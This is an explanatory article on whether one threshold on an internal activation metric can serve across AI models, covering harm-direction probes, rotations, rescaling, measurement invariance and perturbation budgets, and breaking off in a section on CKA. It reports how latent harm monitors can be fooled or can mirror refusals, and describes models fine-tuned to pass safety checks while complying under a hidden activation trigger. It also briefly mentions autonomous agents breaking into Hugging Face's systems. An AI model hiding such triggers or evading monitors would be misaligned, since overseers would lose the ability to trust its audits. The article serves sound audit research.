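# Can one threshold on an internal metric apply to every AI model?

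## What an internal metric is and what one threshold for all models would claim

An internal metric is a number computed from the inner workings of an AI model rather than from the text the model produces. Researchers and auditors use such metrics to study language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A regulator could also base a rule on one. The simplest rule would name a metric, set one threshold that separates pass from fail, and apply that threshold to every model.

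An audit compares a system with existing standards. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists the lack of standard tools and metrics among the obstacles to auditing AI. One threshold for all models would partly fill that gap. But models differ in architecture, size, training and developer, so a score of 3 may not mean the same thing in every model.

### From a request to a score

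One example task is telling harmful requests, such as "How do I break into my neighbour's flat?", from harmless ones, such as "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?". The model's tokenizer, a fixed procedure, first cuts each request into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Tokenizers differ between developers. *Lost in Translation* (2026) points out that the same content yields very different numbers of tokens in different languages, so scores based on the likelihood of a text do not share a unit across languages.

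The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer adds to the vector that the layer below passed on:

vector after layer *l* = vector after layer *l* − 1 + attention output + MLP output

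Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Each adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this stream as a shared communication channel through which an early layer's output can influence any later layer, because components only add to it.

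A property such as harmfulness may then show up as a direction in the stream. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for one in three models from the Llama and Qwen families. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through each model, recorded the activations at a chosen layer and token, and averaged each group. The difference between the two averages is the concept direction. A new request's score is its projection, or how far its activation lies along that direction. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (3, 5) and harmless ones (1, 5). The direction would run along the first number, so a new request at (2.6, 7) would score 2.6.

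A direction like this might reflect incidental wording, so Zhao and colleagues tested it by intervention. They appended a question to harmless instructions about whether the request could cause harm, then added the harmfulness direction to the activations. This moved the models' answers from no towards yes. Adding a separate refusal direction tended to leave the answer at no, which suggests that harmfulness and refusal are distinct inside these models.

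Auditors can also train a probe, a small classifier, on labelled activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds the results, which again gives one score per request.

### Separation, ranking and errors at a cutoff

The separation score measures how well such scores distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. It is the average score of the harmful requests minus the average score of the harmless ones, divided by the pooled standard deviation, which is the typical spread within a group. If the averages are 3 and 1 and the pooled standard deviation is 1, the separation score is 2.

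AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how the scores rank the requests. It is the probability that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. When both groups have bell-shaped scores of equal spread, a separation score of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76, and a score of 2 to about 0.92.

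Both numbers depend on the test material as well as the model. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested harm scores on 15 open models from four developers in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. Every score they read from activations reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on requests similar to the training examples. On requests reworded to make harmful ones look innocent and harmless ones look alarming, Latent Guard, a detector Zhao and colleagues built on the harmfulness direction, fell to a median AUROC of 0.62.

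Neither measure needs a threshold. Once an auditor sets one, every request falls into one of four cells. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) gives these counts for a harm score in Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 565 | 30 | 595 |
| Harmless requests | 1 | 478 | 479 |

The true-positive rate is the share of real cases caught, here 565 of 595, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases flagged, here 1 of 479, or 0.2%. The true-positive rate is 95% because the researchers set the cutoff at the fifth percentile of these same harmful scores. Their comparison of two formulas for the score matters more for a uniform threshold. Both formulas gave identical counts, but the cutoff was 5.4 for one and 17.6 for the other. The model and the requests were the same, and the threshold more than tripled because the unit had changed.

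A threshold can apply to a single request, as in the table, or to a whole model, and both uses raise the same problem of comparison. For example, a model might pass only if its separation score is at least 2. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes a whole-model audit for detecting models whose refusal behaviour someone has removed.

### Why auditors want to look inside

Auditors usually work with black-box access, which means they send a model queries and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that the results then depend too much on which queries auditors choose. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures such as hidden backdoors. A developer that knows the test can also correct the model's answers to it without fixing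 the underlying flaw. White-box access lets auditors inspect the weights, activations and gradients (how the output would shift with small changes inside the model) and train the model further. Grey-box access provides part of this, sometimes including activations. Casper and colleagues also describe an intermediate form in which auditors can run any analysis through an interface but cannot copy the weights. That would be enough to compute the metrics above.

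In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes to detect lies in four language models. With 3,000 transcripts, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 without access to hidden layers and 0.98 with access to one. Even with only 100 transcripts, probes with access to a hidden layer scored 0.92. Internal access helped far more on Mistral's model than on Google's Gemma, where probes that saw only the reply text already scored 0.91, compared with 0.78 on Mistral's. On kinds of lie absent from the training data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access. Internal access hardly helped in fairness audits of small classifiers, as expected when the quantity being measured is a gap between average outputs.

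Mishra and colleagues give a stronger reason for caution. They treated each model's own refusals as a harm detector. On the reworded requests, the models refused a median of 32% of the harmful ones and 4.5% of the harmless ones. At that same false-positive rate, Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful requests when it read the last token of the instruction. It caught 44% when it read the last token before the reply, but there the score followed the model's decision to refuse. Much of the gain came from hedged or unusually worded replies that the researchers' phrase-matching rule had counted as answers. An internal reading can therefore repeat the behavioural test in a form that is harder to check. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) makes the related point that access is not the same as usable evidence.

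Applying one internal threshold to every model also requires every developer to grant the access needed to measure the metric. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. Developers worry about leaks of trade secrets and the staff time needed for supervision. Charnock and colleagues think controlled interfaces and the kind of safeguards used in other industries can probably address both concerns. In practice, access was limited even after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working at OpenAI's offices for six days, and according to Goyal and colleagues, they could not query the main model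 involved.

### Same order, same error rate, same scale

Suppose the access is there and the metric works tolerably well in each model. "The same threshold for every model" can still mean several things, and a small equation helps to keep them apart:

*x* = *a* + *b*·*q* + noise

Here *x* is the score and *q* is the amount of the property the auditor cares about, such as how harmful the model internally represents a request to be. Each model has its own intercept *a*, which is its score when the property is absent, and its own slope *b*, which is how much the score rises with each unit of the property. The noise is everything else that affects the score.

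The weakest claim, **same order**, is that within each model, a higher score means more of the property. This requires only that *b* be positive in every model. A high AUROC supports this claim but gives no reason to prefer one cutoff to another, because doubling every score or adding 10 to it doesn't change the AUROC.

**Same scale**, the most ambitious claim, is that a given score represents the same amount of the property in every model. Ignoring the noise, a cutoff *c* corresponds to *q* = (*c* − *a*)/*b*. If one model has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and another has *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, a cutoff of 3 corresponds to *q* = 3 in the first model and *q* = 1 in the second. If the property is desirable and models must score at least 3 to pass, the first model needs three times as much of it as the second. The first model can even fail while having more of the property than the second, which passes.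 At *q* = 2.5 the first scores 2.5 and fails, while at *q* = 1.2 the second scores 3.4 and passes. People who read a threshold as a level of risk also assume that equal amounts of the property bring equal danger in every model, however its users deploy it.

The **same error rate** claim falls between these. It says that one cutoff produces the same false-positive and true-positive rates in every model. Same scale doesn't guarantee this, because the error rates also depend on the noise. For example, two models could both have *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, with all harmless requests at *q* = 1. If the noise is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1 in one model and 2 in the other, a cutoff of 3 flags 2.3% of harmless requests in the first and 15.9% in the second.

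Equal error rates also don't establish a common scale. In the earlier example of models with different intercepts and slopes, suppose that harmless and harmful requests have *q* = 1 and *q* = 5 in the first model but *q* = 0 and *q* = 2 in the second. Both models then give average scores of 1 and 5. If the noise is equal, every cutoff produces the same error rates in both, although the underlying amounts differ. Equal error rates are enough for an auditor who only wants to bound false alarms, but they don't justify reporting that the two models are equally sensitive to harm.

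The separation score removes part of the difficulty. Subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels *a*, and dividing by the spread cancels *b* as a mere unit. If the two groups differ by *D* in the property, *s* is the spread of the property within a group and *σ* is the size of the noise, the separation score equals

*D* / √(*s*² + (*σ*/*b*)²)

So the slope affects the separation score only through its ratio to the noise, which is an improvement over raw projections. But a rule for whole models uses the separation score as its *x*, and *q* is now a trait of the model, such as how dependably it recognises harm. The relation between this *x* and *q* has its own intercept and slope, and the formula does not make them equal for a small model and a large one.

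### Measurement invariance

Psychologists and survey researchers met this problem long before AI did, and they call its solution measurement invariance. Their standard case is a questionnaire that people answer in several countries. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, use attitudes to immigration in Germany and the United States as an example, and write each answer as an intercept plus a slope times the attitude plus an error, which is the equation above with countries in place of models. They describe three stages:

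- **Same structure** (configural invariance): the same questions reflect the same underlying attitude in each country. By itself this permits no comparison of scores.
- **Same slope** (metric invariance): a unit of attitude moves the answers equally in each country. Researchers may now compare how the attitude varies with, say, age.
- **Same intercept** as well (scalar invariance): researchers may now compare average levels between countries.

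A threshold can mark the same amount of a property in every model only if the metric reaches the last stage. For error rates to be equal too, the noise and the mix of cases must also match across models. Noise is covered by the strict definition that the psychometrician William Meredith gave in 1993, which requires the whole distribution of scores at any given level of the property to be the same in every group. Two models may still score very differently on an invariant metric, and the difference then reflects a difference in the property.

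Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the definition to language models and conclude that invariance between different models "cannot be taken for granted". Their example is a behavioural test, MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer can raise a model's average by training it on legal questions without making it more intelligent in general. They still accept such tests for ranking models, which in the terms used here means that the scores order the models but don't place them on a common scale.

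Internal metrics can fail at the first stage. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that a prompt meant to measure uncertainty in one model may measure refusal policy in another, and the harm score has a similar weakness. Mishra and colleagues describe it as a mixture of a judgment of the request and the model's plan to refuse, in proportions that depend on the model. The mixture also depends on the token where the score is read. They tested how well Latent Guard's score predicted the model's own refusals among harmful requests that other models refused equally often. The AUROC was 0.59 at the last token of the instruction and 0.76 a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template (the fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the reply begins). Those template tokens also affect some models more than others. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, refusals of harmful requests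 fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. Two auditors who both report "the harm score at the last token" may therefore be measuring different properties.

Survey researchers can test for invariance because a questionnaire has several items and many respondents in each country. They fit the equation with separate slopes for each country, then force the slopes to be equal and see whether the fit gets noticeably worse. They then do the same with the intercepts. An auditor with a single metric can't run this test, because a score of 3 fits *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *q* = 3 as well as it fits *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *q* = 1. To tell these apart, the auditor needs either several indicators of the same property or cases where the amount of the property is known from another source.

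Some political scientists, including Christian Welzel, think the demand for invariance is overdone. They argue that the tests penalise the measures on which groups differ most, and that a measure should be trusted if it predicts other facts about the groups. Defenders of the tests reply that such predictions already assume comparable scores. Welzel's objection has some force for AI audits, because an auditor can directly observe how often a model helps with harmful requests and check whether the internal score predicts it. But a correlation across models would be stronger evidence for a ranking than for a particular cutoff. Models far from the general trend could still pass or fail wrongly, and those may be the ones an audit most needs to catch.

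## Testing whether a metric depends on how the model is built

One easy way to tell a change of unit from a change in the property is to compare a model with itself. The auditor measures the model, changes its weights in a way that leaves the next-token probabilities the same on every prompt, and measures it again. A metric of the model's sensitivity to harm should give both versions the same score. If the score changes, the difference comes only from how the weights are written down.

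Yao, Li and Liu (2026) give a rule for this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If a quantity changes when a model's parameters change but its function does not, the quantity is a property of the parameterization and not of the model. A metric that changes this way cannot support a common threshold, but staying the same is not enough, because the metric may still differ between models for other reasons.

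### Rotating the residual stream

A transformer normalizes the residual stream before attention or an MLP reads it. Most recent open models use RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its length (up to a constant) and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, the gain. Rotating a vector changes its coordinates but not its length. For example, (3, 4) can be rotated to (5, 0), and both have length 5. Rotating before or after dividing by the length therefore gives the same result. The order can matter when multiplying by the gains, because they can differ between coordinates. But a matrix multiplication always follows, so an engineer can multiply the gains into that matrix in advance and set them all to 1.

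Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that any rotation of the stream then leaves the outputs unchanged, given four edits to the weights:

1. Rotate the embedding matrix, which supplies the first vector for each token, so that the stream starts out rotated.
2. Apply the reverse rotation to every matrix that reads from the stream. The queries, keys, values and MLP inputs come out as before.
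3. Rotate every matrix that writes to the stream, so that each layer adds a rotated output to a rotated total.
4. Apply the reverse rotation to the last matrix, which turns the final vector into scores for the next token.

Developers have practical reasons to rotate a model's activations, so an auditor may well encounter a rotated model in use. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the activations so they could delete the coordinates that vary least. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B and kept 99% of its performance on standard tasks. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) used random rotations to spread out extreme coordinates before storing the model's numbers in four bits each.

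An older normalization, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction where all coordinates are equal. Only rotations that keep this direction fixed then leave the model's output unchanged. *SliceGPT* removes this restriction by merging the subtraction into neighbouring matrices, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm.

A developer can also rescale the stream while leaving the model's function almost unchanged. If the embedding and every matrix that writes to the stream are multiplied by 10, all the activations in the stream grow tenfold, but the normalization removes the factor each time a layer reads them. The match is not quite exact because implementations add a tiny constant to the length when normalizing. In an ordinary transformer, the factor has to be the same at every depth. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) shows that a factor that varies from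 layer to layer preserves the function only if the network has an extra multiplication, which ordinary transformers lack.

A threshold on raw projections cannot apply to every model, because uniform rescaling changes the scores. A request that scores 2.6 on the harm direction scores 26 when the model's activations are multiplied by 10, so a developer could meet any minimum score by choosing a large enough multiplier.

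### Stretching a head's value vectors

Attention layers contain several heads, and inside a head there is more freedom. The head multiplies each token's normalized activation by a value matrix *W*<sub>V</sub>, takes a weighted average of the resulting value vectors, and multiplies that by an output matrix *W*<sub>O</sub>. Only the product of the two matrices affects the model. For any invertible matrix *R*,

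(*W*<sub>V</sub> *R*)(*R*⁻¹ *W*<sub>O</sub>) = *W*<sub>V</sub> *W*<sub>O</sub>

So *R* can stretch one axis or slant the axes towards each other, and the output matrix undoes the change. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists this freedom separately for each head.

Rescaling a single axis can change a model's separation score. Suppose value vectors had only two numbers, which vary independently. The averages for harmful and harmless requests differ by (2, 2), and the standard deviations within each group are 1 and 2. Along the difference of means, the groups are √8 ≈ 2.83 apart with a standard deviation of √2.5 ≈ 1.58, so the separation score is 1.79. If *R* halves the second axis, the difference becomes (2, 1), both standard deviations are 1, and the score rises to 2.24. If *R* instead multiplies the second axis by ten, the difference becomes (2, 20), the standard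 deviations are 1 and 20, and the score drops to 1.01, because the direction now runs almost entirely along the noisier axis. Under a rule that requires a score of at least 2, the same model fails originally, passes after the halving and fails after the tenfold increase. If each group's values along the recomputed direction are normally distributed, the AUROC also changes, from 0.90 originally to 0.94 after the halving or 0.76 after the tenfold increase.

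The Mahalanobis distance does not have this problem. It takes the whole covariance matrix Σ into account, which records how much the activations vary along each axis and how the axes vary together:

*D* = √(*m*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *m*), where *m* is the difference of means

In the example, *D*² is 2²/1 + 2²/4 = 5. After halving it is 2²/1 + 1²/1 = 5, and after the tenfold stretch it is 2²/1 + 20²/400 = 5, so the distance *D* is 2.24 in all three cases. This distance equals the separation score along the best available direction, the Fisher discriminant Σ⁻¹*m*. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that the difference of means gives a lower score when activations also vary strongly along that direction within each group.

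The difficulty is estimating Σ, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for an activation of 4,096 numbers. An estimate from only a few hundred requests has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant to its diagonal, but this makes the result depend on the units of the axes again. Estimated distances also tend to grow with the width of the activation, even when there is no real difference to detect.

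When the second axis grows tenfold, the second entry of the difference of means also grows tenfold, but a probe's weight on that axis must shrink tenfold to give the same score. An auditor who converts an existing probe this way gets exactly the old scores. A newly trained probe may give different scores, because training usually penalizes large weights and so favours axes with large numbers. Yao and colleagues point out that with such a penalty, only rotations and shifts leave the procedure unaffected.

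The weights that produce queries and keys, the vectors that determine how much one token attends to another, can also be changed in ways that cancel out. For example, a developer can multiply a head's query weights by 10 and divide its key weights by 10 without changing the attention. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that this scales the gradients for the two sets of weights in opposite directions, which can change a ranking of heads by gradient size. Many models encode position by rotating pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys. According to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026), this limits the possible changes to a rotation and a rescaling within each pair. The metric in that paper starts from the product of the query and key matrices, which these changes do not affect.

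### Which metrics pass

In this table, "same" means that the change cannot move the number. The auditor recomputes directions after each change, except in the last row.

| Metric | Rotate the stream | Rescale the whole stream | Invertible map on value vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (norm) of an activation | same | moves | moves |
| Single coordinate, or the largest one | moves | moves | moves |
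| Cosine between two directions | same | same | moves |
| Separation score along the difference of means | same | same | moves |
| AUROC along the difference of means | same | same | moves |
| Mahalanobis distance | same | same | same |
| AUROC of a probe converted with the activations | same | same | same |

The place where an auditor reads the activation matters as much as the formula. A separation score passes this test on the residual stream but fails it on value vectors. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) concludes more broadly that any invertible map can change the coordinates without changing the model's output, so cosines can change. That holds where a weight matrix acts directly on the activation, but in the residual stream normalization comes first and allows far fewer such changes. Some tools record the vector just after normalization,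 with the gains included. The scale of each axis is arbitrary there, because doubling a gain and halving the matching row of the next matrix cancel out. A rule that specifies only "the activation at layer 16" leaves unclear which of these vectors to measure.

In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) ran the test on five models with a metric that looked reasonable. The method counted the directions that stand out in a retrieved text's activations, used them to score the text against an answer, and applied a fixed threshold to decide whether the text contained the evidence for that answer. Function-preserving rotations changed the count in a median of 79% of cases and flipped the decision in 26%. Repeating the analysis with new random seeds and no rotation flipped none of 1,200 decisions.

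The problem came from the baseline, a copy of the activations with each coordinate shuffled separately. The method compares the activations with this copy to judge which directions stand out. Suppose two coordinates are always equal and each has a variance of 1. The variance along the diagonal is then 2. Shuffling removes the correlation and leaves a variance of about 1 in every direction, so the diagonal stands out. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the first coordinate carries all the variance and the second is always zero. Shuffling no longer changes the variance in any direction, so the baseline variance along the first coordinate is also 2 and no direction stands out. Karasan also proved more generally that no baseline built only from the activations can keep each coordinate's distribution, rotate along with the data and remove the correlations between coordinates. Scores based on lengths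 and angles stayed the same under rotation and distinguished the two kinds of text about as well. Shuffling the labels of the requests is also safe, because it doesn't change the activations.

An auditor who has the model's weights can copy this procedure by applying a random rotation, checking at full numerical precision that the outputs still agree, and recalculating the metric. Repeating the calculation without the rotation shows how much the score varies by chance.

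### The precedent of flat minima

Deep learning had a similar dispute in 2017. Many researchers thought that a network performs well on new data when training ends in a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the weights barely raise the error. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, examined networks built from rectified linear units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves such a network's function unchanged but multiplies the curvature of the error along the second layer's weights by α². With α = 10, the minimum becomes a hundred times sharper in those directions, and α has no upper limit. Another definition measures flatness by the volume of the low-error region around a minimum, but this volume is infinite for every minimum of these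 networks.

Research on flatness continued. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), for example, proposed a measure intended to pass the test. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) still argues that there are strong grounds for favouring flat minima, although its synthetic tasks include both sharp and flat models that generalize perfectly. Sharpness could correlate with performance among normally trained networks even if no particular value of it meant anything, and the same could be true of an internal metric.

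### What training does with the freedom

Defenders of a fixed cutoff can reply that training is more likely to produce some equivalent versions of a model than others. Adam, a standard algorithm for training language models, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its results depend on the choice of axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam performs worse after random rotations of the parameters. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), ordinary gradient descent reached the same solution in rotated coordinates to within rounding error, while Adam's solution changed by about a third of its size. Models trained in the same way might therefore settle on similar axes and scales, which would make a failed test mainly a theoretical problem.

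This reply has some support for related checkpoints. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same 5,000 texts through 27 open checkpoints and recorded the largest activation value in each. Ling-mini's largest activation rose by only a third, from 7,648 to 10,240, as its training went from 5 to 20 trillion tokens. Tuning Qwen2.5 32B to follow instructions lowered its largest activation from 30,848 to 22,144.

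No single correction for size would put models from different families and generations on a common scale. The peak activation was 132 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B, a ratio of more than 5,000 between models of similar size. Peaks are extreme values, so typical activations differ by less. Within a family, larger models usually had higher peaks, but the generation could matter more than size. Qwen's peaks rose from version 2.5 to 3, then fell sharply in 3.5.

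Most of the peaks come from a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first. Researchers call such a value a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is more than 1,000 times the median coordinate of the same token. This definition is a fixed cutoff on an internal metric, and it gives odd results. Of the 24 checkpoints in the main analysis of Chen and colleagues, 20 met the definition. Qwen2.5 1.5B did not, despite a peak of 7,968, because its median coordinate was 13.9, while Qwen3-30B-A3B met it with a peak of only 1,512. Rotating the coordinates can also remove massive activations without changing any output. For example, a rotation can turn a lone spike of 1,000 in a vector of 4,096 numbers into 4,096 entries of about 16 each.

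These values are unlikely to disappear from ordinary models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to the weights of one layer, after which the residual stream carries them to later layers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for their answers, but the outlier formed again inside that channel.

Outliers distort some metrics more than others. If two activations share one coordinate of 1,000 and are otherwise unrelated, with a remaining length of 50 each, their cosine is 0.998. A constant outlier cancels in a difference of means, and a score read only at the last token excludes the first token. The separation score is therefore less affected by outliers than cosines or norms averaged over a whole text.

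Models also differ in how the peak changes across layers. Chen and colleagues describe two patterns. In Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, the peak jumps in an early or middle layer and stays high, while in Qwen3.5 and Gemma it rises gradually with depth. Measuring every model halfway through its layers therefore measures some after the jump and others partway through the rise.

### Mixture-of-experts and state-space models

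A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with many smaller ones, the experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Rotating the residual stream can still preserve the model's function, since the router reads the stream through a matrix that can be adjusted to match, as in other components. A developer can also renumber the experts, along with the router's entries, without changing the function, so a metric for "expert 7" has no counterpart in another model. Averaging the experts' internal activations over tokens is also doubtful, since two tokens may have gone through different experts with unrelated coordinates.

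The metric's scale also differs. Chen and colleagues found peaks 23.4 and 14.0 times lower in two mixture-of-experts models than in conventional Qwen models of about the same total size. This comparison covers only two pairs, and Qwen may also have trained the models in each pair differently.

State-space models and linear attention keep a running state of fixed size and update it with each token, rather than looking back at every earlier token. In the simplest form, the update adds the product of a key and a value to the old state, and the model applies an output matrix to the result. An invertible map on the values then carries over to the state, and the output matrix can undo it, just as in an attention head. A separation score computed on the state therefore has the same weakness as one computed on value vectors, because it can change while the model's output stays the same. Fewer maps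 can be undone in variants that normalize or gate the state's output before the output matrix.

Many recent models mix such layers with full attention. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations peak just before each full-attention layer in 12 public hybrids. The positions of the peaks were stable, but their sizes varied between models and between kinds of text. The drop between peaks depends on the design. In one architecture with 1.3 billion parameters, the layers between peaks kept an average of 18% of the peak value when one layer in twelve used full attention, and 78% when one in three did. "The middle layer" could therefore be at a peak in one hybrid and at a low point in another. The models also depend on these activations, since deleting the four largest coordinates at the input to each full-attention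 layer cut average accuracy by 22% to 64%, depending on the model.

### Tokenizers and the length of a text

Differences between tokenizers affect any score that combines many tokens. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when any token's score passes a cutoff, and each harmless token has a 0.05% chance of doing so. If the tokens' scores are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a text of *n* tokens is 1 − 0.9995ⁿ. This chance is 4.9% if one model's tokenizer splits the text into 100 tokens and 7.2% if another's splits it into 150. Neighbouring tokens usually have related scores, which would narrow the gap, but adding tokens can never lower the maximum score.

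Averages can also mislead when models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. If one token scores 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.050 over 100 tokens and 0.033 over 150. If every token instead carries the same signal plus independent noise, the average is less noisy over 150 tokens, and the separation score is 22% higher than over 100, although no token is more informative. Chen and colleagues held the text fixed and tokenized it separately for each model family, which makes the content comparable but not the number of tokens.

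Researchers who compare how well models predict text have solved their version of this problem by measuring loss per byte instead of per token. Loss per token is the average number of bits a model needs to encode the next token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose one model splits a 400-byte text into 100 tokens at 3 bits each, and another splits it into 150 tokens at 2 bits each. The second model's loss per token is a third lower, but both models need 300 bits for the whole text, or 0.75 bits per byte.

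The correction works because token losses add up to a quantity that means the same thing in both models, the improbability of the whole text. The sum of projections on a concept direction has no such shared meaning. Dividing that sum by the number of bytes removes the effect of the token count, but the result is still in each model's own unit. An auditor can at least report false alarms per text or per thousand bytes. Reading the projection at one fixed position avoids the need to count tokens, though the template tokens around that position still differ between models.

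### Perturbation budgets

Some metrics measure how hard an auditor must push a model's activations before its behaviour changes. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built models for which this measurement is the only warning sign. They fine-tuned three small models to keep refusing harmful requests but comply when someone adds a small fixed vector to a middle layer. A fixed probe that distinguished refusals from compliant replies had an AUROC of about 1.0 on both the original and altered versions. A metric can therefore pass every test in the table above and still miss the flaw.

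Their Latent Vulnerability Score does pick it up. An attack searches for the perturbation δ that most encourages a compliant answer, and the score is

drop in harmlessness / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001)

where a separate model rates harmlessness and ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation. In another test, Jiang and colleagues limited the length of the perturbation to 6% of the typical activation norm and counted how often the model complied:

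| | Vulnerability score, original | Vulnerability score, altered | Attack success, original | Attack success, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.22 | 0.56 | 3% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.23 | 0.71 | 9% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.08 | 0.22 | 48% | 82% |

The altered version of each model has a vulnerability score 2.5 to 3.1 times higher than the untouched version, though for Qwen the difference on individual prompts could be due to chance. No single cutoff works for all three models. A cutoff must be 0.22 or lower to catch the altered Qwen, but it would then also flag the untouched Llama, which scores 0.23. Jiang and colleagues say that the absolute score depends on activation scale, and they compare scores only within an architecture.

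The score depends on the scale of the stream because its denominator grows with ‖δ‖, the length of the perturbation. If the stream is ten times larger, a perturbation must be ten times longer to have the same effect. When ‖δ‖ rises from 10 to 100, the denominator goes from 2.4 to 4.6 and the score falls by almost half, even though every output is unchanged. For very short perturbations, the score is roughly proportional to 1/‖δ‖, so scale matters even more. At the embedding layer, the altered Llama reached 25.4 and the altered Gemma stayed below 1. Jiang and colleagues attribute this gap to the scale of the embeddings. ‖δ‖ also covers all positions in the prompt, so it grows with the number of tokens.

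The attack budget also depends on outliers. The attacker may move each coordinate by up to a set fraction, such as 0.1%, of the largest coordinate anywhere in the prompt. If typical coordinates are around 5 and the largest is 10,000, each can move by 10, twice its usual size. If the largest is 100, each can move by only 0.1. A rotation that spreads the outlier across many coordinates therefore shrinks the budget.

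Limiting the perturbation's length to a fraction of the activation norm avoids the problems caused by rescaling and rotation. It also does better in the table, where a cutoff of 50% attack success would sort all six models correctly. But the margin is small, with the original Qwen at 48% and the altered Gemma at 54%, and their confidence intervals overlap with 100 prompts per model.

Such a budget still needs a definition of the norm. If 99 tokens have a norm of 100 and the first has 10,000, the mean is 199, so a push of 6% of the mean norm is about 12% of the norm of every token but the first. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* avoids this by scaling each push to the activation that receives it. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) instead compares seven models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, by adjusting the strength of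 the push until the average concept score reaches a chosen target. This budget doesn't depend on activation units, but the target score has to mean the same thing in all seven models.

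## Correcting scores for width, depth and sample size

A metric that gives the same score to every rewritten version of one model can still be biased towards large models over small ones. Any score computed from a limited number of inputs is partly due to chance, and the size of that effect depends on the number of inputs, the width of the activations and the number of layers the auditor searches. A threshold that ignores these factors will be easier for some models to reach than for others.

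The effect is easiest to calculate for similarity scores. An auditor might use such a score to require that a new model resemble a reference model already shown to be safe.

### CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap

Suppose two models process the same *n* inputs. The first model's activations form a table *X* with one row per input and *d*<sub>x</sub> columns, and the second model's form a table *Y* with *d*<sub>y</sub> columns. After subtracting each column's average, the usual linear form of centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

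CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator measures how strongly the coordinates of one model vary with those of the other, and the denominator adjusts for how much each model's activations vary on their own. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either model's activations doesn't change it, but stretching a single axis does.

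Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores distances and asks only which inputs lie close together. For each input *i*, the auditor lists its *k* closest neighbours in the first model, *N*<sub>X</sub>(*i*), and in the second, *N*<sub>Y</sub>(*i*), and averages the share that the lists have in common:

overlap = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> |*N*<sub>X</sub>(*i*) ∩ *N*<sub>Y</sub>(*i*)| / *k*

If the lists have 10 entries each and share 4 on average, the overlap is 0.4.

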